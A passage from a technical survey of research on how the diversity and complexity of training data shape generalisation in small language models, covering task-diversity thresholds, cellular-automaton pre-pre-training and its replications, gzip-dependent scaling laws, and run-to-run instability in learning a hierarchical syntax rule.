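Performance changed gradually as the number of tasks rose, so Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by increasing the number of training sequences without adding any tasks. Below the threshold, which lay between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ tasks, the extra sequences tied the model more closely to its list of tasks and made it generalise worse. Above the threshold, they brought the model closer to ridge regression and improved generalisation.

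To test whether the models above the threshold had trained too briefly to memorise their tasks, the researchers trained a smaller model for four times as long, and its threshold did not move. Below the threshold, this model came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away from it. Doubling the number of tasks delayed this turning point by roughly 40%, but above 2¹⁰ tasks there was no turning point. The researchers also tested whether a model with too many tasks to store remembers them all imprecisely. They blurred the Bayesian average by the amount that gave it the best results on new tasks, and the transformer still beat it.

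The position of the threshold depends on several things:

- Task dimension: it was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension.
- Model size: a model with half as many layers and half the embedding width had a threshold of about 2¹¹·⁵, or 2,900 tasks. Making this small model wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the larger model had no effect.
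- Weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters: more of it lowered the threshold, but also made the models less accurate.

The growth with dimension is modest compared with that of the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), a mathematical study of a simplified transformer, likewise measures task diversity as the number of tasks divided by their dimension.

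### Why models stop memorising

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in linear regression, in a classification task and in a task where the model estimates the mix of balls in an urn. The paper explains the pattern as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising gives a lower training loss, but the memorised solution has to contain every task, so it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, while the general solution does not need to store them. If training favours simple solutions at first and gives more weight to loss as evidence accumulates, a model will generalise early and memorise later, and the switch will come later when there are more tasks.

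A formula based on this trade-off, with three fitted parameters, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. It also accounts for Wurgaft and colleagues' finding, in all three settings, that models trained at intermediate diversity can learn to solve new tasks and then lose the ability if training continues.

A Bayesian account of this kind suggests that models should always end up memorising. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found instead that, above a clear threshold of task diversity, models never moved from ridge regression to memorising. It lists limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons, but reaches no firm conclusion.

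*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) offers an answer for a different task, using two-layer transformers trained on sequences from K Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. A model can predict the next symbol by memorising the K tables and working out which one produced the sequence, or by counting how often each symbol has followed the current one so far. Counting works for any chain.

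Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains went straight to memorising, while those trained on more learned to count first. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to competition between two circuits, or groups of connected components inside the network. Training gives more weight to whichever circuit currently predicts better, and the other then receives smaller updates. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would have ended up more accurate. To test this, the researchers slowed down only the counting circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold.

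They also infer a second, higher threshold, above which the network cannot reliably store any of the chains and so keeps counting indefinitely. Between the two thresholds, it counts for a while and then memorises. The evidence for the upper threshold is less direct. The counting period grew longer as K rose, in a way that suggests it becomes infinite at some finite K, but no experiment can rule out that a model would memorise after more training.

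The race between strategies also makes results vary between training runs. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with different random seeds on 94 chains, which is at the lower threshold. Some learned to count early, while others still had not after 50,000 steps. Well below or well above the threshold, the seed has much less effect on which strategy wins. Adding diversity can therefore increase or reduce the variation between runs, depending on which side of the threshold the data start from. Researchers have also studied this kind of variation in language models by varying the number of distinct syntax trees, as a later section describes.

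These thresholds are all numbers of tasks, but many similar tasks may still cover a narrow range. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied how much of the space of regression tasks the training data covered. The training tasks were points on a sphere within a chosen angle of one pole, and the test tasks lay near the opposite pole. Transformers solved the test tasks once that angle reached about 120°, and this threshold was about the same regardless of the number of dimensions.

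### Facts in varied contexts

The same fact can appear in many different sentences in ordinary text, and a model trained on only one of these sentences may be unable to produce the fact in another. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) built a small artificial version of this problem in *Facts in Stats*.

The facts are 100 pairs of tokens, each with a source and a target, like a country and its capital. Ten templates serve as sentence patterns. Each template produces a sequence of 50 tokens, mostly filler from a Markov chain over three symbols, with a slot for the source in the first half and a slot for the target in the second. The diversity setting is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training, so a fact appears in one template at 0.1 and in nine at 0.9. The researchers then tested each fact in the templates where it had not appeared.

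At every setting, each fact and each template appeared in the training data about equally often. Only how they were combined changed, so any effect must come from the variety of contexts rather than the amount of repetition.

The researchers used three designs. The templates differed in the statistics of their filler, in the positions of their slots, or in both. For each test, they gave the model the first half of a sequence, let it write the second half, and took three measurements:

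- position accuracy: whether the model puts a fact token in the target slot and filler everywhere else;
- factual accuracy: whether the only fact token it writes is the correct target;
- statistical loss: the divergence of its filler predictions from the template's true probabilities.

Every model eventually scored perfectly on all three measures when tested on templates in which the facts had appeared during training. More diversity slowed the learning of facts but had little effect on the other two measures. Results on unseen combinations of facts and templates depended on the design.

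| What differs between templates | Recall of facts in new templates, low diversity | Recall of facts in new templates, high diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Filler statistics | slight delay | slower to learn, then succeeds |
| Slot positions | severe failure | slightly slower, then succeeds |
| Both | failure | slower to learn, then succeeds |

A fixed slot is a strong clue to where the fact belongs, which probably explains why low settings did so little harm in the design with varied filler. The effect on the other two measures also depended on the design. Position accuracy fell at settings of 0.1 and 0.2, but only when the slots moved. Statistical loss worsened with prolonged training at settings below 0.3, but only when the filler differed between templates. When each fact occurs in just one template, a model can learn to infer the template from the fact token, and then make errors when the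 fact appears in a different template.

The best amount of diversity depended on how long the models were trained. After about 3,000 steps, intermediate diversity gave the best recall in new templates. Models trained on highly diverse data were still behind, but they kept improving and had caught up by 16,000 steps. Models trained on data with very little diversity did not recover, except in the design with fixed slots. Their recall in familiar templates was nearly perfect, so a test on familiar material would not have revealed the problem. To a user, such a model would seem sensitive to phrasing, answering correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

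Behnia and colleagues repeated the experiment using models with one and ten layers instead of four. Deeper models learned faster and slowly became better at placing facts, but recall still failed at very low diversity. In the design where both properties varied, the researchers also combined the filler of one template with the slots of another. Accuracy on these new templates was lower overall but varied with diversity in much the same way.

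### Tracing the failures inside the network

The model can represent a solution that works everywhere, since training on diverse data finds one. That solution also fits the low-diversity data perfectly, so the model must fail because training on that data finds a different solution. Behnia and colleagues moved parts of a well-trained model into a new one to locate the source of the failure.

The embedding layer turns each input token into a list of numbers, and the unembedding layer turns the network's final list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. The researchers took a model trained at a diversity of 0.1, froze everything except the unembedding layer, and retrained that layer on data with a diversity of 0.9. Performance barely improved, so the earlier layers had not extracted the information that the unembedding layer needed. They then froze the earlier layers of a model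 trained on diverse data and retrained its unembedding layer on low-diversity data, and the model reached perfect performance. When they let the earlier layers train on the low-diversity data as well, performance fell.

They then trained new models at a diversity of 0.1, each with some parts copied from the well-trained model. The table gives the results after 10,000 steps for templates that differ in both properties.

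| Copied parts | Statistical loss | Position accuracy | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 54% | 48% |
| Unembedding | 0.75 | 59% | 60% |
| Attention patterns | 0.17 | 97% | 32% |
| Embedding | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |
| Attention patterns and unembedding | 0.11 | 99% | 83% |
| Embedding and unembedding | 0.00 | 99% | 89% |
| All three | 0.00 | 99.9% | 96% |

A good embedding layer was enough to repair the filler and the positions, but the model then usually put the wrong fact in the right place. To get the facts right, the model also needed a good unembedding layer, combined with either good embeddings or good attention patterns. Copying only the unembedding layer sped up learning but did not repair the failure by the end of training.

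The unembedding layer also accounts for the slower improvement in recall at high diversity. In ordinary training, recall improved more slowly as diversity rose from 0.5 to 0.9, but with a copied and frozen unembedding layer, it improved at about the same pace at every setting.

These tests show which parts of the network have to carry information about the combinations that the new model had never seen, but not that a better training method could extract that information from low-diversity data alone. The copied parts came from a model that had learned the same 100 facts in nine of the ten templates, so they supplied information about most of those combinations.

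### Rules that work for any word

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied a rule that depends only on the pattern in which words repeat. Each prompt contains a three-word example and the first two words of a second one. In "dog cat dog sun tree", the example follows the pattern ABA, so the answer is "sun". In "dog cat cat sun tree", the pattern is ABB, so the answer is "tree". The researchers used arbitrary tokens and drew new ones for every prompt.

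They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small (about 90 million parameters) and looked for an internal representation of the rule that did not depend on particular tokens. They averaged the network's internal activity at the third token, where the two patterns first differ, over many ABA prompts and separately over many ABB prompts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one token. Then, while the model processed a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB one. If the model relies on a general representation of the rule, its answer should change from "sun" to "tree". The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the answer switches.

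The flip rate rose with the size of the vocabulary. When the models first reached 95% accuracy, it was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. The models with 100 tokens solved new prompts correctly, so accuracy alone did not show that they worked differently. Training on ten rules instead of two raised their flip rate from 5% to 95%. The flip rate also rose with the number of different training prompts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, it was near 0% for 200 prompts and 100% for 100,000 or more, although the models trained on the fewest prompts could not solve new ones at all.

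In the vocabulary experiment, enlarging the vocabulary also makes each token rarer and reduces the share of possible prompts that appear in the training data. Every model trained on 2 million different prompts. With 50 tokens, this is nearly a fifth of all possible prompts, and each token appears in about 160,000 training prompts. With 10,000 tokens, it is a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and each token appears in about 800. The experiment shows that a larger vocabulary causes the change, but not whether the reason is the number of tokens, the rarity of each one or the share of possible prompts in the training data.

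In another experiment, Li and Webb gave the models a misleading shortcut by reserving some tokens for the A role and others for the B role. When every token had a reserved role, a model could identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two. At test time, they swapped the roles, so a model relying on the old associations would choose the wrong rule. Models with 100 tokens failed this test when every token had had a reserved role in training. Models with larger vocabularies applied the rule correctly at every level of association, even when the shortcut would have worked on all their training prompts. A larger vocabulary makes it harder to learn each token's role separately, but no harder to compare two tokens.

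These effects also appeared without attention. A multilayer perceptron, a simpler network that lacks it, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs with 10,000 tokens, although it needed about twice as many steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy. It also failed the swapped-role test with small vocabularies and passed it with large ones. A second task, in which the model had to remember which attribute belonged to which name, gave broadly similar results, but the flip rate was already 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens and was still 44% with complete association.

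### Longer training and larger models

In all these experiments, a model can fit the training data with either a narrow solution or a general one. As diversity increases, the narrow solution requires the model to store more tasks, handle more contexts separately or learn the role of more tokens, while the general solution stays about as complex as before. Entropy rises as a side effect. In the ABA task, the choice of tokens contributes about 22 bits per prompt with a vocabulary of 50 and 53 bits with a vocabulary of 10,000, but the answer remains completely predictable from the prompt. Random word choice made one of the toy corpora pure noise, but it is useful here because a rule connects the words.

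Longer training does not have a consistent effect. It destroyed the general solution with a moderate number of regression tasks or Markov chains, but eventually produced one in the ABA task with small vocabularies, as shown by a sharp rise in the flip rate long after accuracy had levelled off. The difference probably comes from the training loss. Memorising a list of regression tasks gives a lower loss than ridge regression can, so further training leads towards memorising. In the ABA task, the rule already gives perfect answers, so memorising cannot improve on it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* describes grokking, a late change from memorising to a simpler solution with the same loss, as the reverse of what happens in regression. But this explanation does not cover the facts in fixed templates, where the general solution also fitted the training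 data perfectly and the models still had not found it after 30,000 steps.

Larger models sometimes needed more diversity to generalise. The larger regression model's threshold was about eight times the small one's. In the ABA task with 50 tokens, a two-layer model with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate, while the standard twelve-layer model had 0%. The small model took longer to become accurate, and Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Widening the larger regression model did not move its threshold, so these results do not show that the largest commercial models need enormously more diverse data. Nobody has measured such a threshold for a commercial model.

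Raventós and colleagues note that it is hard to divide a language corpus into tasks, let alone count them, so it is unclear how anyone would measure a similar threshold for language models. Instruction diversity in fine-tuning, covered in a later section, is easier to measure because people write the instructions as separate tasks. The regression threshold also changes with dimension, model size and weight decay, so a figure such as 2¹⁴ does not apply directly to web text. The useful prediction is the qualitative one that repeating a narrow set of tasks can make a model worse at new ones, while the same amount of additional training on a broad set can make it better.

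Facts, like words, occur with very uneven frequencies in real text, whereas these experiments gave every task, fact or token a similar share of the data. Behnia and colleagues name noisy and unbalanced data as a next step for their method. Their result on varied contexts has some support from a more realistic setting. In a 2023 study they cite, Allen-Zhu and Li trained larger models on artificial biographies and found that the models could answer questions about a person only if the facts had appeared in several wordings during pretraining.

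The small models' internal mechanisms only partly match those of pretrained language models. Earlier work had found that pretrained models solve problems like the ABA task with three types of attention component: one recognises the abstract roles, another continues the pattern of roles, and the last finds the right word. Li and Webb found only the first type in their models, which applied the rule by a different method. They suggest that a wider variety of rules might produce the other two.

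## Experiments that vary the complexity of artificial training data

The experiments above made training data more varied. Other researchers have changed the complexity of the patterns in the data, from plain repetition to apparent disorder, and tested which data best prepare a model for a different task. Much of this work starts from the idea of a best point between order and disorder, which Chris Langton described in 1990 as computation at the "edge of chaos".

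### Elementary cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together, step by step, according to one fixed rule. In an elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a table of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such tables. This is Rule 110:

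| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule's number is its row of outputs read in binary, since 01101110 is 110. Starting from a single 1, and treating everything beyond the edges as 0, the rule produces these rows:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
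| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 |

In the first step, the cell to the left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 001 and becomes 1, while the cell to the right has 100 and stays 0. In the third step, the middle of three 1s has the neighbourhood 111 and becomes 0. On a wide row, the pattern soon becomes intricate. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row.

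Stephen Wolfram sorted these rules into four classes by what they do from a random start:

- Class I: all cells soon become the same.
- Class II: the row settles into simple repeating patterns.
- Class III: the pattern looks chaotic and does not repeat.
- Class IV: complex structures form, as in Rule 110.

For all 256 rules, the current row completely determines the next one, so the conditional entropy of the next row is zero. Even the chaotic rules are therefore not noisy in the sense used here. The rules differ in how complicated the pattern becomes over time and how well a program can compress it.

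### One model for each rule

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate GPT-2 models on different elementary cellular automaton rules. Each training sequence recorded 100 cells over 60 steps, and the model predicted the next row. The researchers then replaced each model's input and output layers and trained only the new layers on other tasks, keeping the rest of the network frozen. A model could therefore do well on these tasks only if the frozen part already computed something useful.

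The researchers graded the rules mainly by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct substrings in a sequence. For three of the tasks, they measured learning speed as 1 divided by the number of passes a model needed to reach 80% accuracy (20% for Nim). For chess, they used final accuracy.

| Task | What the model predicted | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | the next colours of squares that change colour in a fixed order | 0.73 |
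| Hard reasoning | the next state of shapes that change colour, rotate and move at once | 0.39 |
| Chess | the next move in games between strong players | 0.44 |
| Nim | the best move in a game of taking objects from heaps | 0.63 |

All four correlations are statistically significant, but complexity accounts for only about 15% of the variation between rules in the hard reasoning task and 19% in chess. The results looked similar with other measures of complexity, such as compressed size and the Lyapunov exponent, which describes how fast a small change in the starting row spreads.

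On average, models trained on chaotic and complex rules learned the reasoning tasks faster than those trained on uniform and periodic ones, and models trained on Class IV rules did especially well at chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" of complexity. There is good evidence that performance improves as complexity rises towards this level. The evidence that it declines beyond it comes largely from models trained on certain chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, which did worse at hard reasoning and chess.

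The researchers suggest that such rules may be too random to predict. But Rule 150 sets a cell to 1 when an odd number of the three cells are 1, and Rule 105 does the opposite. Both are simple and perfectly predictable one step ahead, so their poor results may come from something particular to these functions. Class III as a whole still did better than the simple classes on the reasoning tasks.

### Attention to past states

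A model can solve any elementary rule by learning its table of eight outputs and applying it to the current row, so it never needs the earlier rows. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that their models gave more attention to the last ten rows when the rule was more complex, with a correlation of 0.66. The model trained on Rule 168, which produces uniform rows, gave little attention to earlier rows. The model trained on Rule 179, whose pattern alternates every two steps, attended to every other row.

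They conjecture that models trained on simple data can learn a trivial solution, whereas models trained on complex data learn to combine information from several steps, and that this skill carries over to other tasks. They had expected one-step prediction to be too easy to produce this effect, so they also trained models to predict five steps ahead, but the one-step models did better.

Another experiment also suggests that the order of rows in time matters. The researchers shuffled the rows of each sequence, which kept every row intact but removed the link between one row and the next. Models trained on the shuffled data learned the easy reasoning task much more slowly, and some never reached 80%. This shows that complicated-looking rows are not enough on their own, but it doesn't establish that attention to the past causes the transfer. Testing that would require training a model on a complex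 rule while preventing it from using earlier rows.

The amount of training is another possible explanation. Training stopped early when the validation loss no longer improved, and in a separate experiment in the paper, models needed fewer tokens to learn simple rules, so the models trained on simple rules probably also trained for less time.

### Cellular automata before text

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used automata to prepare models for ordinary language. Their automaton is a 12 × 12 grid of cells in ten colours, and each cell's next colour depends on the 3 × 3 block around it. A full table for such a rule would have a billion entries, so they used a neural cellular automaton, in which a small neural network with random, fixed weights computes the new colours.

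Every training sequence had its own rule. The language model received the grids one after another, with each token representing four cells, and had to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. This is a form of in-context learning, and training on a single elementary rule gives a model no practice at it.

The researchers trained models on 164 million automaton tokens, a stage they call pre-pre-training. They then kept all the weights except the input and output layers, and pretrained the models on text as usual. These are the results for models with 1.6 billion parameters, averaged over four random seeds:

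| Text | Perplexity without automata | Perplexity with automata | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (OpenWebText) | 14.66 | 13.82 | 5.7% |
| Mathematics (OpenWebMath) | 8.11 | 7.70 | 5.1% |
| Code (CodeParrot) | 1.92 | 1.84 | 4.2% |

On web pages, this is a reduction of about 0.09 bits per token. Models of up to 3 billion parameters also reached an ordinary model's final loss 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, counting the automaton tokens. Adding 1.6 billion tokens of extra web text in the first stage helped less than the 164 million automaton tokens.

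Gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score with one attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%.

Lee and colleagues controlled the complexity of artificial data by its gzip ratio, which is its compressed size as a percentage of its original size. They compared data from automata in four bands: 20–30%, 30–40%, 40–50% and above 50%. The 30–40% band helped most with code, which had a ratio of 32%. The band above 50% helped most with web pages, which had ratios of 60–70%, as did mathematical text. The researchers propose matching the complexity of the artificial data to that of the target text.

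For code, the benefit peaked in the middle of the complexity range. For web pages, the highest band tested was the best, so the experiment does not show that too much complexity reduces the benefit. Varying the number of colours in the automata gave a different result. Automata with more colours generally produce data that are harder to compress, but the benefit from ten or fifteen colours levelled off as the amount of automaton data grew, while the benefit from two colours kept increasing.

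### Replications and their limits

Seven months later, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these experiments in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They trained a 400-million-parameter model on about 9 billion tokens of web pages, with and without first training it on 164 million automaton tokens. The automaton tokens improved perplexity by 5.4%, compared with the 8.6% that the original work reported for this model size. They attribute the difference to details of the model and data split that they had to guess.

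They then reduced the standard deviation of the embedding table's initial random values from 1 to 0.02. This alone improved the model without automata by 9.0%, and the automata no longer made a measurable difference. Lee and colleagues had already considered whether better starting weights could explain their gain. They tried two ways of setting the weights that needed less computation, and neither helped much, but they had not tried reducing this standard deviation.

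Stern and colleagues repeated the search for the best amount of automaton data under the new starting weights only in a second set of experiments, which used 336-million-parameter models and tuned each method separately. Automaton data still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even compared with the best starting weights. The advantage disappeared with 1 billion tokens.

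In those comparisons, the models given artificial data also received more compute. When the researchers instead held total compute fixed, training on text alone gave an equal or lower validation loss every time. Repeating the same 100 million tokens of text was more useful than training on any of the artificial data they tried. The result also held for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

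They also found that earlier studies had restarted the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, between the two stages, even in comparison models that trained on text throughout. In their own runs, this restart made the comparison models worse, so the earlier studies may have overstated the benefit of the automata. Models trained first on automata began to lose what they had learned from them as soon as training on text started. Mixing the automata into the whole of training prevented this, but did not reliably improve predictions of text.

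These experiments used only automata with a gzip ratio above 50%, so they do not test whether the best complexity depends on the type of text. Lee and colleagues did compare complexity bands, but they used the original starting weights, and it is unknown whether the bands would rank in the same order with better starting weights.

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) compared automata of different complexity. They trained GPT-2 models first on one-dimensional automata with either 16 or 256 possible values per cell, and then on a small corpus of English, Dutch and Chinese. The 16-value automata lowered the loss on text throughout training, while the 256-value automata gave an early advantage that disappeared by 220 million tokens. The initial weights already had the smaller scale of 0.02, so the effect that Stern and colleagues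 found probably does not explain the gain. Stern and colleagues also found that automata help when text is scarce, which is consistent with a gain on this small corpus.

A rule with 16 possible cell values covers 4,096 neighbourhoods of three cells, and one with 256 values covers about 16.8 million. The models' context held 512 tokens, so it could include at most an eighth of the smaller rule's neighbourhoods and 0.003% of the larger rule's. Both kinds of automaton are deterministic, but the larger rule's output may be close to noise for a model with so little context. The number of values also changes how often each token occurs, so the datasets differ in more than complexity.

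Models that first trained on random numbers, which contain no pattern, do not fit a simple curve from order to disorder. They ended with a slightly lower loss than models that started from scratch, and so did better than models first trained on the 256-value automata. The automata may have done worse because they taught the models an unhelpful structure. They changed the weights a great deal without making language easier to learn, whereas the random numbers barely changed the weights.

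The improvement in loss did not carry over to tests of grammar and comprehension. The 16-value automata raised scores by about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Extra English text from Wikipedia raised them by about 1.2 points and lowered the loss far more than any artificial data did.

### A scaling law that depends on compression

*gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) studied how the complexity of training data affects the best use of a computing budget. The data came from probabilistic context-free grammars, which expand a symbol like "sentence" into other symbols, choosing at random among the permitted expansions, until only words remain. The simplest grammar had 3 symbol types, 20 words and at most 2 expansions per symbol. The most complex had 100 symbol types, 2,000 words and up to 100 expansions per symbol. The data's gzip ratios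 ranged from 0.11 to 0.61.

He trained models of six sizes, from 4.2 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on up to 100 million tokens from each grammar, and fitted a standard formula to the final losses. He then let every constant in it depend on the gzip ratio H:

L(N, D, H) = E(H) + A(H)/N^α(H) + B(H)/D^β(H),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the estimated floor under the loss, and the two fractions are the extra loss from a model that is too small and from too little data. Each constant is a straight-line function of H. The exponents, for example, are α = 1.16 − 0.87H and β = 1.55 − 2.34H. As data become harder to compress, both exponents fall, but β falls faster, so each additional token helps less.

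Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because at that point nothing is gained by shifting a little computing from parameters to data or back. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

The table applies this to a tenfold increase in computing, using the exponents that Pandey fitted for three of the grammars.

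| gzip ratio | α | β | Increase in parameters | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.053 | 1.307 | 3.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.32 | 0.930 | 0.597 | 2.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 0.60 | 0.559 | 0.140 | 1.6 times | 6.3 times |

For the simplest grammar, most of the extra computing should go into a larger model, and for the hardest one nearly all of it should go into more data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and data equally for web text, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing. Code compresses better than ordinary prose, so the law implies that models for code should be larger and train on less data than models for prose.

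Two control experiments suggest that vocabulary size alone does not cause the shift. With the vocabulary fixed at 300 words, α and β still fell as the gzip ratio rose. They hardly changed across three grammars with different structures but similar gzip ratios, between 0.32 and 0.40.

The numerical law is much less certain than the general trend. The straight line for β reaches zero at a ratio of 0.66, and beyond that the formula predicts that more data would increase the loss. The published constants include negative values for E, such as −1,693, which are impossible for a loss. The constants are probably natural logarithms, since otherwise the term for model size would be below 0.002 for every grammar, even with the smallest model. If so, E is practically zero for one of the more complex grammars, even though that grammar's random choices must leave some uncertainty. The worked reading uses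 only the exponents, but the fit estimates them together with E, so an error in E can distort them.

The largest model had 14 times as many parameters as training tokens, whereas commercial models train on many more tokens than they have parameters. Pandey acknowledges that the work does not show whether the law predicts scaling on real text. The experiments also measured only each model's loss on the grammar it was trained on, so they do not show which level of complexity transfers best.

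### Why the best complexity is hard to locate

All these studies measure complexity with compression or something close to it, which cannot separate structure from noise. This matters less for cellular automata, because a deterministic or nearly deterministic rule produces even the parts that gzip cannot shorten. In the grammars, every expansion is a random choice, which adds at most 1 bit of entropy with two options and up to 6.6 bits with a hundred. The most complex grammar therefore had both more rules to learn and more noise obscuring them, and either could have slowed the learning.

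Compression ratios are also hard to compare across kinds of data because they depend on how the data are stored. A sequence drawn at random from ten equally likely colours is pure noise, but if each colour is stored as one byte, an ideal compressor can still shrink the sequence to 42% of its size. The similarity between the ratio of the best automata for code and that of code itself may therefore be partly a coincidence of format.

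The best complexity probably also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that harder rules needed more training tokens. On Rule 110, their model with 708 million parameters reached a low loss with fewer tokens than one with 85 million, which did better than one with 67,000. Data that are close to noise for a small model may have a learnable pattern for a large one, as the theory of epiplexity also implies. If so, the rules that transfer best should become more complex as models grow. None of these studies tested this by repeating the transfer experiment across rules with models of different sizes.

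## Repeated training runs and the instability of learned rules

Most of the experiments so far compared models trained on different data, with only a few random seeds for each dataset. That is enough to estimate an average effect, but measuring how much results vary between runs takes dozens of runs on the same data. Testing whether the data affect this variation means repeating those runs on several datasets, which is practical only with very small models.

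In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained such models on a miniature English with a vocabulary of 72 words. They varied the complexity and diversity of the sentences separately and trained 50 models on each version.

### Two rules for forming a question

The models learned to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right with either of two rules:

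- the linear rule: move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front;
- the hierarchical rule: move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

The rules agree on this sentence because its first auxiliary is also the main one. They disagree when a clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule is named after the syntax tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases and clauses, where the main auxiliary sits higher than the one in the inner clause.

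The training questions and the in-distribution test questions all fit both rules, so a model scores 100% on the in-distribution test whichever rule it uses. Only the hierarchical rule gives the right answers in the out-of-distribution test, so a model scores 100% there if it always applies that rule and 0% if it always applies the linear rule. A score in between means that the model applies neither rule consistently.

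Each training set also contained statements that the model only had to copy. Qin and colleagues varied these statements and kept the questions the same. Some statements were centre-embedded, with a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, and others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. None of the 50 runs trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule for questions, but most runs did when all the statements were centre-embedded.

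The researchers attribute this to the information that helps a model predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, each verb closely follows its subject, so nearby words are enough to predict the verb's form. An embedded clause puts other nouns and verbs between the subject and its verb, so the model predicts better if it tracks which verb belongs to which subject. It can then use the same tracking to find the main auxiliary in a question.

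A second task gave a similar result. The models changed sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense, where the verb should agree with "zebra", not the nearer "peacocks". The grammar corpus in the first section has the same agreement rule. Most runs failed on such sentences when only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, and most succeeded when half were.

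### Swings during training

Qin and colleagues trained every model for 300,000 steps and tested it every 2,000 steps. They measured the instability of a run by the mean absolute change in out-of-distribution accuracy from one test to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) · Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

where TV stands for total variation, T is the set of tests and Acc_t is the accuracy at test t. Over 150 tests, a run that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% has a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points. A run that keeps alternating between 40% and 60% has a total variation of about 20 points.

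Every model trained on the original version of the data scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test when the training loss levelled off, so all of them were applying the linear rule. Accuracy then rose, smoothly in some runs and with large swings in others. In some runs the swings lasted until the end of training, even though the parameter updates were by then getting steadily smaller.

None of this was visible in the training loss or the in-distribution accuracy, which were steady within each run and nearly identical across seeds. Every model reached 100% on the in-distribution test. A developer who checked only these figures would have concluded that all 50 models had learned the same thing.

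Swings in accuracy within a training run can cause variation between runs. If a model's accuracy is still swinging when training stops, its final score depends on the stopping point, and models with different seeds will be at different points in their swings. Runs can also differ without any swings if some settle on one rule and some on the other.

### From memorising to a general rule

Qin and colleagues varied diversity by changing the number of distinct syntax trees among the statements. Two sentences have the same tree if swapping words can turn one into the other, as with "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples". Each dataset had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements, and all the statements were centre-embedded. The results fell into three regimes.

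| Distinct syntax trees | Accuracy during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable | memorises familiar sentence structures |
| About 5 to 20 | large swings | differs between seeds |
| 50 or more | stable | applies the hierarchical rule generally |

The researchers confirmed the memorisation by measuring how much each test sentence's tree differed from the nearest tree among the copied statements. When all the statements shared one tree, the models applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that tree or a similar one, but their accuracy on the most dissimilar sentences was about 25%, the level of random guessing. With five trees, accuracy no longer depended on similarity, which suggests that the models had begun to extend the rule to unfamiliar structures.

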